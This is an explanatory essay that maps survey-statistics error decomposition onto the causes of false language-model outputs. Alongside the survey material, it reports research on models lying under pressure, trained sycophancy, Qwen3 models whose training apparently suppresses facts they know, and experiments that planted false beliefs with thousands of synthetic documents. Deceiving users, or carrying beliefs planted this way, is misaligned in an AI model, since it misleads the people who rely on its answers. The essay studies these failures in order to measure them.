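# A total error decomposition for untruthful language model outputs

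## What is total survey error, and can it really be split into parts?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false things for different reasons. A model may repeat a mistake from its training text, repeat somebody's lie, or make something up. Its later training may also have rewarded it for saying what people wanted to hear. A single error rate combines all these causes, so it doesn't show what to fix. Survey statisticians have had a similar problem since the 1940s, and they responded by breaking the total error of a poll or census into parts, each with its own cause and remedy. The same approach has been proposed for the false statements of language models, but nobody has fully carried it out. How promising it looks depends partly on how well it works for surveys.

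Total survey error is the difference between a survey's estimate and the true value in the population. *Error Profile for the 2024 NIS-Child* (Seeskin, Skalland and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a large American vaccination survey, uses this definition. The error includes chance variation in who is sampled and everything else that can go wrong in collecting and handling the answers.

### Where a survey goes wrong

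Suppose the head of a school with 1,000 pupils wants to know how many hours of homework the average pupil does in a week. The office's list of pupils dates from September and lacks the fifty who joined later. If those fifty differ from the rest, the result will have coverage error. The head picks 100 names from the list at random. Another hundred would have given a slightly different average, and that difference is sampling error. Forty of the hundred never return the form, and pupils who do little homework are probably overrepresented among them, which produces nonresponse error. Of the sixty who reply, some misremember and some exaggerate to look diligent. Both cause measurement error, the gap between a recorded answer and the true one. A secretary types 15 where a pupil wrote 1.5, which is processing error.

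*The total survey error framework*, a chapter in the online social research textbook Bit by Bit, divides such errors into those of representation (whom the researcher talks to) and those of measurement (what the researcher learns from the conversation). Eliminating one kind does not eliminate the other, so a perfect sample of pupils who all exaggerate their hours still gives the wrong number.

### Bias, variance and errors that cancel

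Each part of the error can do two kinds of damage. Imagine, as Bit by Bit suggests, running the same survey 1,000 times. The 1,000 estimates will scatter around some average. The distance from that average to the truth is the bias, and the spread of the estimates around their own average is the variance. Statisticians combine them in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth:

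mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true figure is 6 hours. Long, careful interviews with a handful of pupils might average exactly 6 over many repeats, with a variance of 4, so the mean squared error is 0 + 4 = 4. A quick form sent to many pupils might average 7, because pupils exaggerate by an hour, but have a variance of 0.25. Its mean squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and its estimate is usually closer to the truth despite the bias.

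Published polls tend to report only sampling variance. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, note that survey statisticians have long recommended the mean squared error instead, while pollsters have stuck to the margin of error. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes an October 2012 poll of 609 people in Tennessee that put Republican support at 63.4%. The election result was 60.4%. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly four points, so this one miss could be chance. To separate bias from chance, researchers had to average many polls of the same race and compare the average with the result. For presidential elections from 2000 to 2012, they found an absolute bias of about one point. Total error, combining bias and variance, was about twice what most reported margins would suggest.

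Errors can also cancel each other out. In the school example, suppose the idle pupils don't reply, and the true average among those who do is 7.5 hours, which is 1.5 hours too high. Suppose also that everyone who replies forgets about Sunday evening and reports 1.5 hours too little. The survey's estimate is then 6 hours, which is exactly right. If the head now collects the missing forms, the nonresponse error disappears but the reporting error remains, so the estimate drops to 4.5 hours and the survey is less accurate than before.

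*Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective* (Smith, 2011) gives an example of errors that cancel out in one statistic but not in others. If a clerk records a 35-year-old as 53 and a 53-year-old as 35, the age distribution is still correct, but any analysis that relates age to another variable contains two large errors.

A net error near zero is weak evidence that its component errors are small. After the 2020 US census, the Census Bureau (2022) ran a follow-up survey and estimated a net error of −0.24%, or about 782,000 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same survey estimated 18.8 million omissions, meaning people whom the census did not count correctly. Duplicates, other wrong entries and filled-in records offset nearly all of these omissions. The census also undercounted Hispanic people by 4.99% and overcounted non-Hispanic White people by 1.64%. The National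 Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) includes the argument that a census with a nearly perfect total but errors that varied between groups could be less fair than one that missed 1% or 2% of every group, because governments use the counts to divide up seats and money.

### Filling in the blanks

Some of those census records relied on imputation, which means filling in a missing answer with an estimate drawn from other data. For instance, a pupil who skipped the homework question might be given the average of their classmates' answers. In the 2020 census, the Census Bureau had only a head count for 2.8% of people and imputed their characteristics. Another 0.6% needed more extensive imputation.

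Statisticians impute missing values because leaving them blank can also distort results. *Statistical Standards*, the rules of the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), notes that adding up a column with gaps in effect treats each gap as a zero. But an imputed value in a file looks just like a reported one, so NCES requires staff to identify every imputed value and publish the share of the data they imputed. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C2* lists similar safeguards: flagging the value, naming the method, keeping the original entry, and checking imputed values against a "truth deck" of known values.

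The flags matter most for judging uncertainty. A panel report from NISS, the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, warns that analysts who treat imputed values as reported ones can badly underestimate their standard errors (the usual measure of how far an estimate may stray by chance). If the school's head fills in forty blank forms with the average of the sixty real ones, the file appears to hold a hundred answers, forty of them identical. The average stays the same, but its standard error comes out about 40% too small.

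### A real decomposition

The National Immunization Survey-Child estimates the share of American children who have had each recommended vaccine. *Vaccination Coverage by Age 24 Months Among Children* (Hill, Yankey and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Interviewers call random cell phone numbers, question the adult who knows most about the child's vaccinations, and ask permission to contact the child's doctors, who then receive a questionnaire by mail. In 2024, 23.4% of eligible households completed the interview, and usable medical records came back for 51.4% of those children.

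Seeskin and colleagues, who work at the research organization NORC and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), set out to measure the survey's total error. Write μ₀ for the true vaccination rate among all children aged 19 to 35 months, μ₁ for the rate among those whom the phone list can reach, μ₂ for the rate among those who end up in the data, and μ̂ for the survey's estimate. Then

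μ̂ − μ₀ = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₂ − μ₁) + (μ̂ − μ₂)

The brackets hold the coverage error, the nonresponse error, and the error among the children actually observed. This last error contains both measurement and sampling error, which the team then reports separately. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are, and in that sense any survey error can be split into parts. But calculating the parts requires μ₁ and μ₂, which the survey itself cannot supply and which may not be obtainable elsewhere.

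The results below are in percentage points. A minus sign means the survey's figure is too low, and the brackets give the range that contains the error with 95% probability under the team's model.

| Part of the error | Measles, mumps and rubella (one dose) | Combined seven-vaccine series | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.2) | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.4) | National Health Interview Survey, 2012 and 2023; the immunization survey's own 2017 round |
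| Nonresponse | 0.1 (−2.4 to 3.4) | −2.0 (−6.6 to 2.7) | National Health Interview Survey, 2023 and 2024 |
| Measurement | −2.6 (−3.6 to −1.5) | −8.2 (−11.1 to −5.2) | Matches with state and local vaccine registries, 2017 and 2019 |
| Sampling | 0.0 (−1.1 to 1.3) | 0.1 (−2.9 to 3.1) | The 2024 survey itself |
| Total before adjustment | −2.5 (−4.7 to 0.6) | −10.2 (−13.6 to −6.3) | All of the above |
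| Total after adjustment | −2.1 (−4.3 to 1.0) | −9.2 (−12.6 to −5.3) | All of the above |

Reweighting adjusts the estimate by giving more weight to children from groups that the sample underrepresents, but it helps only a little. The published rate for the seven-vaccine series was 71.0%, so a total error of −9.2 points implies a true rate of about 80%.

The coverage figure is easy to reconstruct. Since 2018 the survey has called only cell phones, so it misses homes with just a landline (0.2% of children in 2023) and homes with no phone (1.2%). In 2017, when interviewers still called landlines, the seven-vaccine rate was 16.6 points lower in landline-only homes than in cell phone homes. For homes without a phone, the latest direct evidence is from 2012, when the gap was 4.7 points. Multiplying each gap by its share of children and adding the results gives about 0.09 points. Both gaps are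 uncertain, especially the landline one, but so few children live in the homes the survey misses that even a large error would hardly change the total.

The measurement figure has better evidence behind it. In 21 jurisdictions in 2017 and seven in 2019, researchers matched children in the survey with the local vaccine registry. They classed a child as underreported if the doctors' reports and the registry together showed the child was up to date, but the doctors' reports alone did not. They found this for 2.7% of children for the measles vaccine and 8.3% for the full series, where one lost record is enough to make a complete set look incomplete. Because the team assumed that every vaccination a doctor reported had happened, this method can't detect doses that were reported but never given.

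A change in the fieldwork offers some support. The collection of doctors' records ended two months early in 2023 but ran its full length in 2024. For children born in the same months, the estimated share with four doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine by 19 months was 69.3% in the 2023 sample and 72.1% in the 2024 sample. Seeskin and colleagues think the longer collection period is the likely cause. Only three of the eighteen measures they compared rose significantly at the 5% level, though most of the others also rose.

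The nonresponse estimate is the weak one. The survey ends up with usable data for only about 2.8% of the children it set out to reach, so the nonresponse error depends heavily on what the other 97.2% are like. The team compared the survey with the National Health Interview Survey, which interviews people face to face and had a response rate of about 45%. That survey no longer collects children's vaccinations, so the team imputed them with a statistical model fitted to the children in the immunization survey. The team acknowledges that the model predicts poorly. More seriously, the method assumes that children with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of being vaccinated in both surveys. If parents who hang up on interviewers also tend to avoid vaccines, for reasons that no recorded characteristic captures, the comparison will miss it. The estimate of −2.0, with a range from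 −6.6 to 2.7, perhaps shows only that the size of the nonresponse error is unknown but probably not enormous.

The error can be split into parts here, but the parts have different kinds of support. Arithmetic almost guarantees that one part is small, another comes from records of the same children, and the third is largely a modeling assumption. Readers can't tell from the final sum which part is which.

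### What the method leaves out

Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, observe that the designs needed to estimate many components of total survey error are a heavy burden, and that most surveys do without them. They see the framework's lasting value in planning, where it helps researchers balance costs against errors. Groves and Little (2011), in *Missing Conceptual Components, and Design-Based/Model-Based Viewpoints*, likewise call the measurement of many components burdensome and lagging. Lyberg (2012), in *Survey Quality*, says most assessments are incomplete because nobody can include every source of error. Eisele, Rhoda and colleagues (2013) go further in *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a review of household health surveys in poorer countries, where they say the size and direction of errors other than sampling error are "almost always unmeasurable". The immunization survey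 is an exception because registries and a second national survey were available, though the team still had to borrow numbers from 2012.

The parts also affect one another. Smith points out that poor interviewers both make more mistakes and get fewer people to respond, and that sensitive questions lead some people to refuse and others to lie. Seeskin and colleagues assumed that their components were independent, but concede this may be wrong. There is also no single agreed list of components. The statistician W. Edwards Deming named thirteen factors in 1944 and admitted that they were not always distinguishable. According to Smith, every major account since has divided the error differently. The immunization profile treats processing error as a kind of measurement error instead of listing it separately.

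A more basic limit is that the framework needs a true value. The CDC profile explicitly excludes errors in deciding what to measure, which can be large. In the 2008 General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 25.4% of respondents wanted more government spending on "welfare" and 70.2% wanted more on "assistance to the poor". If both questions are meant to measure the same attitude, Smith argues, at least one of them is badly in error. If they measure two related things, there may be no error. Calculation can't determine which interpretation is right. Smith adds that on obscure questions a respondent's true value may simply be "don't know", in which case any definite answer is a mistake.

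### How developers build and test a language model

Researchers have begun to apply the total survey error framework to language models. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a paper on models that stand in for survey respondents, describes a version that traces errors to stages of the simulation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes "Total Evaluation Error", which treats the stages of a model test as sources of error.

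A language model is first trained on a corpus, an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and other writing. In this stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in the text, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This process does not directly take truth into account, so the model is trained to predict the text of a hoax in the same way as that of an encyclopedia entry.

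After pretraining, a model can continue almost any document but is an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, or rewards for results such as a correct solution to a math problem. When someone asks a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. If the software picks partly at random, the same question can get different answers.

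Testers measure how often a model's answers are right with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring. The person or program that marks the answers is the grader. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 14,042 questions in its full test set. The grader in *Sample What You Say* (2026) is a program that finds the first letter from A to D in the reply and compares it with the right one. A model can also abstain by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". This kind of grader has no separate mark for abstention, so abstaining scores no better than confidently picking the wrong letter.

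## What are the four sources of untrue output, and how do they match survey errors?

A fact goes through several steps before a chatbot states it. Somebody writes it down, a developer collects the page, a model learns from the collection, and later the model answers a question about it. Write T for the true answer, B for the model's belief and S for the answer it states. The chain is then

T → training text → B → S

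If somebody asks for the capital of Australia, T is Canberra. The training text presumably contains this fact many times, so B is Canberra too. If the model answers "Canberra", S equals T.

The three letters follow *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure. Under its definitions, a model is inaccurate when B differs from T, and it lies when S differs from B and it intends the listener to accept S as true. "Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally in several ways, and the word implies nothing about consciousness. On some questions a model has no B, because it lacks the knowledge or its answers conflict, and Ren and colleagues record those cases separately.

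### Three links and four sources

An untrue output is an assertion in which S differs from T. Abstentions and labeled fiction don't count. The proposed decomposition attributes untrue outputs to four sources, each of which begins at a particular link in the chain.

A corpus error comes from training text that was written sincerely but is mistaken or out of date. Many people have written that humans use only 10% of their brains, for example, and a model that gives this answer is repeating their mistake. A 2015 article that names a country's president could have been accurate then but be misleading now.

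A corpus lie also begins with false text, but the author knew it was false. Suppose a company pays for hundreds of web pages claiming that its supplement cures anxiety. A model trained on those pages then outputs the claim in reply to a worried user. The model learned the claim the same way it learns true ones, and only the company was dishonest.

Confabulation begins at the next link, where the text contains no answer for the model to learn and the model produces a plausible one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

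*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. In an example from the paper, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (KRAS G12D). *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

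Training-induced deception begins at the last link, when the model has learned the truth but post-training has rewarded it for saying something else. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of Chinese models whose developers train them to censor politically sensitive topics. When the team asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions, one model replied that the Chinese government had always been committed to protecting them. Qwen3 models occasionally answer such questions correctly, which the team takes as evidence that the models have the knowledge and that training suppresses it.

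That inference is plausible, but the training text may have contained both official denials and accurate reports. A model might then sometimes repeat one and sometimes the other without suppressing anything, and the denials would be corpus lies. The models' frequent refusals to discuss the same topics do favor the team's explanation. Still, the case shows a weakness in the working definition of belief. A tester who put these questions to Qwen3 neutrally would mostly get the official line, and consistency alone would suggest that the model believes it. When the topic itself triggers the falsehood, testers need evidence about B other than consistent answers to neutral questions.

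The wording of a false answer rarely shows which link failed. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it, and notes that a gap in knowledge, a trained habit of agreeing with users, or some goal of the model's could each produce the same sentence. The supplement company's web pages could also be the source of the claim.

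The published division closest to this one is by Farquhar and colleagues. They separate confabulation from three other problems: consistent errors learned from bad data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They consider it unhelpful to call all of these "hallucination", the usual word for a model's fluent falsehoods. But they don't distinguish honest mistakes in the data from deliberate falsehoods.

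Other researchers divide the causes by stage of development. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, name four sources: missing or false knowledge, overconfidence, flawed post-training, and the way the software picks tokens. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, look for causes at six stages, from collecting the data to using the finished model. A list of stages helps developers see where to intervene, but it can put different problems under one heading. Zhang and colleagues, for example, group missing knowledge with false knowledge, although more text might help with the first and the second needs better text.

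### Adding up the parts

Suppose a tester puts a fixed set of questions to a model and somehow knows both the truth and the model's belief in every case. Let U be the share of replies that are untrue. Then

U = E + L + C + D + M + R

where E is the share that are corpus errors, L corpus lies, C confabulations, and D deceptions by a model whose belief is correct. M stands for mixed cases, in which a model lies from a mistaken belief, and R for residual errors that fit nowhere else. Each untrue reply goes into exactly one category, and R takes the leftovers, so the equation holds by definition, as the one for the immunization survey did. Finding the numbers is the hard part, and nobody seems to have done it for all six terms of any model.

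An untrue answer can have more than one source. Suppose a model believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A user insists that it is Melbourne, and the model, which training has rewarded for agreeing with people, answers Melbourne. If the developer corrects only the belief, the model will still answer Melbourne, and if the developer trains away only the habit of agreeing, it will answer Sydney. The model will answer Canberra only if the developer does both.

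Suppose the user had said Canberra, and the model had agreed while still believing the answer was Sydney. The model would be lying, because its statement contradicts its belief, but the statement would be true. U omits this lie because it counts only untrue statements. The honesty score of Ren and colleagues includes it because the score compares S with B and ignores T. A measure of untruth and a measure of lying therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

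On yes-or-no questions M is always zero, because a model that believes the wrong answer and states the opposite gives the true answer. With four options, if a model with a wrong belief lies by choosing at random from the other three, one such lie in three would be true and the other two would count toward M. The format of a test therefore affects how many lies count as errors.

A forecast of a remedy's effect can also be wrong if it ignores true lies. A hypothetical model gives 200 untrue replies to 1,000 questions: 50 corpus errors, 10 corpus lies, 80 confabulations, 30 deceptions from a correct belief, 10 mixed cases and 20 residual errors. Another 5 replies are lies that happen to be true. The developer then retrains the model so that it always states its belief. The 30 deceptions become true, the 10 mixed cases stay false because the model now states its mistaken beliefs, and the 5 true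 lies become false. The total falls to 175, whereas subtracting all the deceptions and mixed cases would have given a forecast of 160.

In the homework survey, too, one error hid another until the head fixed the first. But the parts of the survey's total error could be positive or negative. The terms of U are shares of false replies, so none can be negative, and a low U means that every term is low. Errors in U cancel only within individual answers.

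A model can also have a low U because it often declines to answer. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, so U means little without the share of abstentions. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a well-trained model will make some errors after pretraining even if its training text contains none. Removing every mistake and lie from the text would reduce E and L to zero but leave the other sources of error.

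### What the four sources leave out

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Other models did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, and finding it requires no obscure fact because the question contains the word. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the error to a poor model rather than to poor training text.

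A model's structure can make errors unavoidable. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words beginning with "He", it uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't distinguish the sentence that should end in "her mind" from the one that should end in "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however accurate its training text.

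Kalai and colleagues list two further factors. Some problems are too hard for any ordinary computer, such as decrypting a securely encrypted message without the key, and a model that offers a solution anyway will almost certainly be wrong. Unfamiliar prompts can also cause errors. For example, some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question differs from what they saw in training.

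Other surveys include more cases that fit none of the four sources. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50 instead of 30. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of a passage about a friend named Hill. The summary calls the friend Lucas, even though the user's message contains the correct name.

Random token sampling adds a different kind of error. If a model assigns the right name a probability of 98%, sampling will still produce something else about once in fifty tries. S then differs from B, but the model was not trained by reward to make that statement, so this is residual error and not deception. Zhang and colleagues add that models sometimes stick to an early mistake and build on it, even when they can identify it as a mistake.

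The boundary between residual error and confabulation is the hardest to draw. DeepSeek-V3's count of the Ds changed between trials, as did the birthdays it gave for Kalai, so a test that only detects unstable answers would put both in the same category. Farquhar and colleagues in fact use their method on mathematical word problems as well as trivia. A workable rule might be to call an answer a confabulation if the model lacked a fact, and a residual error if the question contained everything the model needed. To apply that rule, the tester would have to know why the model failed, which the answers alone don't show.

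### Lining up the sources with survey errors

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) has already extended total survey error beyond surveys to digital traces, the records people leave online, such as posts, likes and page views. In one example, a researcher wants to measure approval of the US president from Twitter. Twitter's users are not a cross-section of voters, which produces something very like coverage error.

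If a researcher collects search queries with the keyword "Trump", the results will include queries about Melania Trump and "playing a trump card" but omit queries that say only "the president". Sen and colleagues consider this problem only loosely related to measurement error in a survey. They also add an error for the influence of the website, since character limits and the site's norms affect what people post. Much of the text used to train language models consists of such traces, so it has these problems before a model learns anything from it.

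*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) applies the survey framework to the data used to train predictive models. It also describes Total Data Quality, an extension that other researchers designed for data of any kind. These frameworks make the following matches more plausible, although none was designed to classify a chatbot's false statements.

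| What goes wrong | Nearest survey error | Kind of untrue output |
|---|---|---|
| The training text doesn't contain the fact | Coverage error | Confabulation |
| The text contains the fact only once or twice | Sampling error | Confabulation |
| The text states something false | Measurement error | Corpus error or corpus lie |
| The model fills a gap without saying so | Imputation without a flag | Confabulation |
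| Post-training rewards a false statement | Alteration of answers after collection | Training-induced deception |

Measurement error covers two of the four sources, mistakes and lies, just as it covered both the pupils who misremembered and those who exaggerated. For a language model there is a reason to separate them, since people who lie usually have a motive. Their falsehoods may cluster around products, politics and reputations, and they may keep producing new ones after a developer removes the old ones.

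Confabulation takes up three rows because it requires both a gap in the model's knowledge and something that leads the model to fill it. The model could abstain instead, so coverage and sampling problems explain why it lacks the information but not why it answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute the answering to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

Coverage gaps and sampling gaps can be hard to tell apart. A birthday that nobody ever published is a coverage gap, like a pupil missing from the school's list, because no way of collecting text would find it. A birthday that appeared in a single local obituary is like a pupil on the list whom the random draw may or may not select. A slightly different collection of pages might have omitted the obituary or included a second mention. Kalai and colleagues connect the share of facts that appear exactly once to how often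 a model invents facts of that type.

Item nonresponse may be a better match for missing facts than coverage error. Gruber and colleagues distinguish unit nonresponse, where a survey has no data on a person, from item nonresponse, where it has some of the person's answers but not others. Adam Kalai has published many papers, so a model has probably seen a good deal of text about him that doesn't mention his birthday. That is closer to item nonresponse.

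The next step closely resembles imputation, in which a statistician fills in a missing record from similar ones. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which dates from 2001. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, dated 2002. DeepSeek gave one about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong, but they sound like dissertations by a computer scientist of that generation, which is roughly what imputation would produce. None of the answers carried the flags that the Census Bureau and NCES require for imputed values.

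Statisticians, however, use imputation to get totals and averages right, and they can tolerate errors in individual records. If a school imputed random dates for a hundred missing birthdays, its count of birthdays per month would be about right, but nearly all of the hundred dates would be wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for one person's birthday gets a single guess of this kind, which is probably wrong. Coverage error differs between surveys and chatbots in the same way. The 950 pupils on the school's list provide a good deal of information about the average homework of all 1,000, but other people's birthdays provide essentially none about Kalai's.

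The loosest match is between alteration after collection and training-induced deception. The secretary who typed 15 for 1.5 made an honest mistake, but the deception is more like a head telling the secretary to raise the low figures before anyone sees the report. It may also arise without any such instruction, for instance if the people who rate a model's answers prefer the ones that agree with them.

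### Two surveys in a row

Deception seems to fit in two places because there are two surveys. A model resembles a survey of the world's text, since it produces answers from a collection of written claims about the world. A benchmark is a survey of the model. Its questions are a sample of everything people might ask, the model is the respondent, and the grader does the processing.

The survey error that matches a source of untruth can depend on whether the survey is of text or of the model, so any comparison should specify the survey. In the survey of text, training-induced deception is an alteration made after the data was collected. In the survey of the model, it is ordinary measurement error, because the respondent knows the answer and doesn't give it. Confabulation is an unflagged imputation in the survey of text and a respondent's guess in the survey of the model.

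*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* deals only with the survey of the model. It estimates how much scores vary with things like the choice of judge and the wording of a prompt. It does not assess whether the judges are correct, because that requires outside evidence about the truth.

Testing adds its own error to the six terms. If Û is the error rate that a benchmark reports, then

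Û = E + L + C + D + M + R + test error

Unlike the other terms, test error can be negative. A faulty answer key makes true replies look false, which raises Û. A lenient grader lowers Û by accepting false replies. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders may occasionally accept an incorrect bluff. The two faults can offset each other, so Û may be close to U even on a badly flawed test.

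### Where the analogy fails

The training text is not a sample that anyone designed for the purpose. Sen and colleagues make the same point about digital traces, which websites record for their own reasons before any researcher gets involved. Gruber and colleagues object that data are always designed, deliberately or not, and the way developers have chosen training text partly supports their objection. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 selected web pages that were similar to high-quality reference texts, and the developers of Llama 2 gave extra weight to factual sources such as Wikipedia.

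Such choices are a design of sorts, but a survey statistician also needs to know each item's chance of selection. When the head drew 100 names from a list of 950, every listed pupil had the same known chance, and the standard error follows from that. Nobody knows the chance that a given fact will end up in a training text, and there is no list of all facts, so we can't calculate what is missing.

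It is also unclear what counts as one respondent. Sen and colleagues caution against treating each online trace as an independent report from a different person. If a thousand websites copy the supplement company's press release, treating each copy as a separate respondent would count the company a thousand times.

A single false claim, such as one wrong birthday, also has no variance, because variance shows up only over many repeats. A tester can look for it by repeating the question. Farquhar and colleagues typically sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Answers that differ in meaning suggest confabulation, while a wrong answer that keeps coming back suggests something the model learned. This resembles the difference between variance and bias.

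Asking the same model ten times is not equivalent to repeating a survey, because it reruns only the last step, in which the software picks the tokens. The equivalent of surveying the school again would be to collect a new training text and train a new model on it, which would be extremely expensive to do many times for a large model. The difference matters especially for confabulation, because a model with no information about Kalai's birthday may give the same wrong date a hundred times in a row if the software always picks the most probable token. By the test of consistency, that date would count as the model's belief.

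## How do mistakes and lies in the training text reach the answer?

During pretraining, a program adjusts a model to predict text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 100 pages in the training text ask what happens if you break a mirror. On 60 of them the next words promise seven years of bad luck, and on the other 40 they say only that the glass breaks. Let p be the share of pages that continue with the superstition and q the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is

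loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q equals p, which here means q = 0.6 and a loss of 0.67. A model that gave the superstition a probability of 1% would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be 2.77, and more training would push it back toward 60%.

The answer also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, the claim about bad luck appears in 60% of the replies. If it always takes the most probable answer, the claim appears in every reply, even though it is on only 60% of the pages.

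The value of p depends on what people write, which can differ a lot from what they believe. Probably few people think that a broken mirror brings bad luck, but hardly anyone writes that it doesn't. A true claim can appear in text less often than a false one because it is too dull to write down.

The model predicts the next words from everything before them, so p is the share only among pages that begin in a similar way. A folklore site and a glass manufacturer's safety leaflet continue differently, and one model can learn both patterns. It may then repeat a superstition after a prompt that resembles the folklore site and give the correct answer after one that resembles the leaflet.

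### Imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, named this kind of error the imitative falsehood, a false answer that is highly probable given the training text. They contrasted it with a failure to learn, such as when GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A larger model might get the arithmetic right, but it should also be better at predicting text full of misconceptions, so Lin and colleagues expected imitative falsehoods to become more common with size.

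To test this, they put together 817 short questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly. Examples include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and which relative you can't marry in California. They tried the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model first.

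An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who had internet access and about two minutes per question. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's, so more than a third of the model's answers were truthful but uninformative. Changing the prompt significantly affected how often GPT-3's answers were truthful, but not how often they were both true and informative. The prompts apparently affected how often the model made a claim more than what it claimed.

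Larger models were generally less truthful, as the team had expected. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When the team asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror" and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Several checks suggest that the result did not come from odd phrasing that confused GPT-3, which was a concern because the team had kept questions that model got wrong. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although the team had not filtered the questions against it. Larger models did better when the team changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that subtler weaknesses, in meaning rather than form,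 are harder to rule out.

Lin and colleagues later added results for several models released after the benchmark, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had post-training on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could also browse the web. These models did better than the earlier ones, though still much worse than the person. The team had predicted that post-training would help more than size. Since the developers had added other methods to prediction, the improvement doesn't show that the training text had become more accurate or that prediction had stopped favoring popular errors. The finding that larger models are less truthful describes an earlier generation, most of which had no post-training, and it would be a mistake to apply it to current chatbots.

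### Experiments with planted falsehoods

Lin and colleagues inferred that the false answers came from the training text, but they didn't test this by changing the text. Other researchers have since added known falsehoods to training text and measured the effect.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 documents that another AI model had written as though a false claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 claims of varying plausibility. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, after the model's training text ended. Another was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. One of the least plausible was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the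 square.

The team also varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. The model typically began to favor the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents it answered direct questions in line with most of the plausible claims, while its agreement with the blatantly false ones kept rising with more documents. The original model's probability for a claim predicted much of the variation between claims, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. A falsehood needed less support in the new text if the earlier training text had already made it seem likely.

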